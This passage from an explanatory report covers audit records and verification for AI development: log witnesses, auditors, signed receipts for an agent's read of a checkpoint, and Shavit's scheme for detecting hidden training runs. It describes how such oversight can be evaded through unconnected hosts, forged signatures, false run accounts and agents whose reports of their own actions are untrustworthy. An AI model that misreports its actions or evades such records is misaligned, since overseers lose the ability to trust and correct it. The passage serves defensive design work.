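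A cloud provider is a separate company from the developer, unless it trains its own models, as Google does, but it records only what its customer asks for. NIST's draft on AI data centres, by Guo and Tomlinson, divides responsibility for security among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with more emphasis on the operator, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. Such a division can leave the read at 02:14 unrecorded if the provider expects the developer to turn on read logging and the developer assumes it is already on. Participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence, according to ExecutiveGov.

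An outside auditor with a full copy of the log offers the best protection against the developer. But the auditor would then hold a map of the developer's systems and a great deal of secret research, probably with a smaller security budget than the developer's. It would also have to receive 43 TB a day. A witness avoids both problems because it stores only tree heads, and a year of them takes up a few hundred megabytes even with all the signatures. However, a witness can't produce a record that the developer has destroyed.

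It is probably best for the security team to keep the full records in locked storage, outside witnesses to sign the tree heads, and an auditor to hold one of the key shares and a copy of the most important 5% of records. The auditor's copy would grow by a manageable 2.2 TB a day. The agencies also recommend independent auditors, though The Vanguard USA describes their task as assessing controls and monitoring, not keeping records.

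Even this combination can't force a developer to create a record. The witnesses can see when the number of reporting hosts falls, but if a developer never connected 200 of its hosts to the log service, they would see no drop. To detect the omission, an auditor would have to compare the number with purchase records, power use or a count of the hosts in the building.

### Records made for agents

Several research designs from 2026 deal specifically with agents' records. One of these, Agent Flight Recorder, protects only the events that reach it, so if the harness never reported the 02:14 read, evidence of that read would have to come from the storage service's record.

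NovaFabric's weakness is that the operator can sign a false account when the run ends. With outside witnesses, the operator would have to commit to an account within a minute, which would leave less time to invent a false one but would not guarantee that the account is true.

Another approach is for the system that receives a request to sign a receipt. For the 02:14 read, this could work as follows:

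1. Agent B signs a request that names the checkpoint, its grant and a random number.
2. The storage service checks the signature and the grant, then sends the file.
3. It signs a receipt with the request's hash, the time, the number of bytes and a serial number for that agent.
4. The agent's harness and the log service each keep a copy.

The random number stops anyone from presenting an old receipt as a new one. Gaps in the serial numbers reveal any missing receipt except the last, as with numbered log records, so an investigator also has to ask the storage service for the latest number. Signing adds little overhead because the service can issue one receipt for a complete read instead of one for each of its 8,000 pieces.

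A receipt is better evidence than the agent's statement that it read one checkpoint, because the agent can't forge the storage service's signature. The receipt doesn't show what the agent did with the file. If someone stole and used agent B's key, the receipt would name the wrong agent.

Its value also depends on who owns the receiving system. In the running example, the developer owns both the agent and the storage service, so it could create a false pair of signatures or serve a file without any receipt. In the Hugging Face case, the receiver was another company with no reason to help OpenAI hide anything. If both companies had recorded the same request number, they could have seen that they were investigating the same incident without relying on the stolen credentials that happened to connect the two. TechRadar also recommends that companies trust the receiving system's log and treat an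 agent's account of its own actions as a claim.

### Proving what the machines computed

All these designs start from records that the developer agrees to make. Governments that want to enforce limits on AI training may need to check a developer, or another country, that would prefer to hide a training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023).

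Each accelerator would occasionally save a hash of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector could retrieve later. For each run, the developer would keep a training transcript consisting of the data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. An inspector would collect hashes from a random sample of accelerators and ask the developer to show which run had produced each one. Governments would also track the sale of AI chips, so that nobody could assemble a large cluster that inspectors didn't know about.

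The sample can be small. If a developer uses a fraction *f* of its accelerators for a hidden run, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then:

chance of finding the run = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 800 of 80,000 accelerators are in secret use, f is 1%, and checking 300 gives a 95% chance of selecting at least one of the 800. The inspector also needs that accelerator to have saved a hash during the run.

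The inspector can test the transcript by repeating part of the training from one saved checkpoint and checking whether it leads to the next. Repeating everything would take as much computing as the original run. If the transcript has 100 segments and the inspector repeats three, the test uses 3% of the original computing but has only a 3% chance of catching a single false segment. It is much more likely to catch a transcript that is false throughout.

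This would independently check the scheduler's log, since a hidden training run leaves hashes on the accelerators even if someone has deleted the job. It wouldn't reveal the theft at 02:14, because copying a file needs almost no computation and the weights would match an approved run.

Shavit described a framework, not a working system, and several parts remain difficult. The same training steps can give slightly different numbers on different machines because rounding depends on the order of the calculations. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer might hide changes within them. Someone with years of physical access to the accelerators might also find a way to alter what the chips save.

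*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to verification, intended to avoid dependence on any one method. They include security features inside AI chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower programmes. A developer would have to defeat several of these to hide a large training run. But the paper also found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested.

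A monitoring device would have to satisfy two parties that distrust each other. The developer would worry that the device might leak the weights, and the inspector would worry that the developer had fed it false data. Each would want to examine the design and take apart units it had picked at random, and neither could safely have unsupervised access to the device afterwards. Nobody has shown that such a device can keep up with the traffic of a large training cluster while a well-funded state is trying to falsify what it records.
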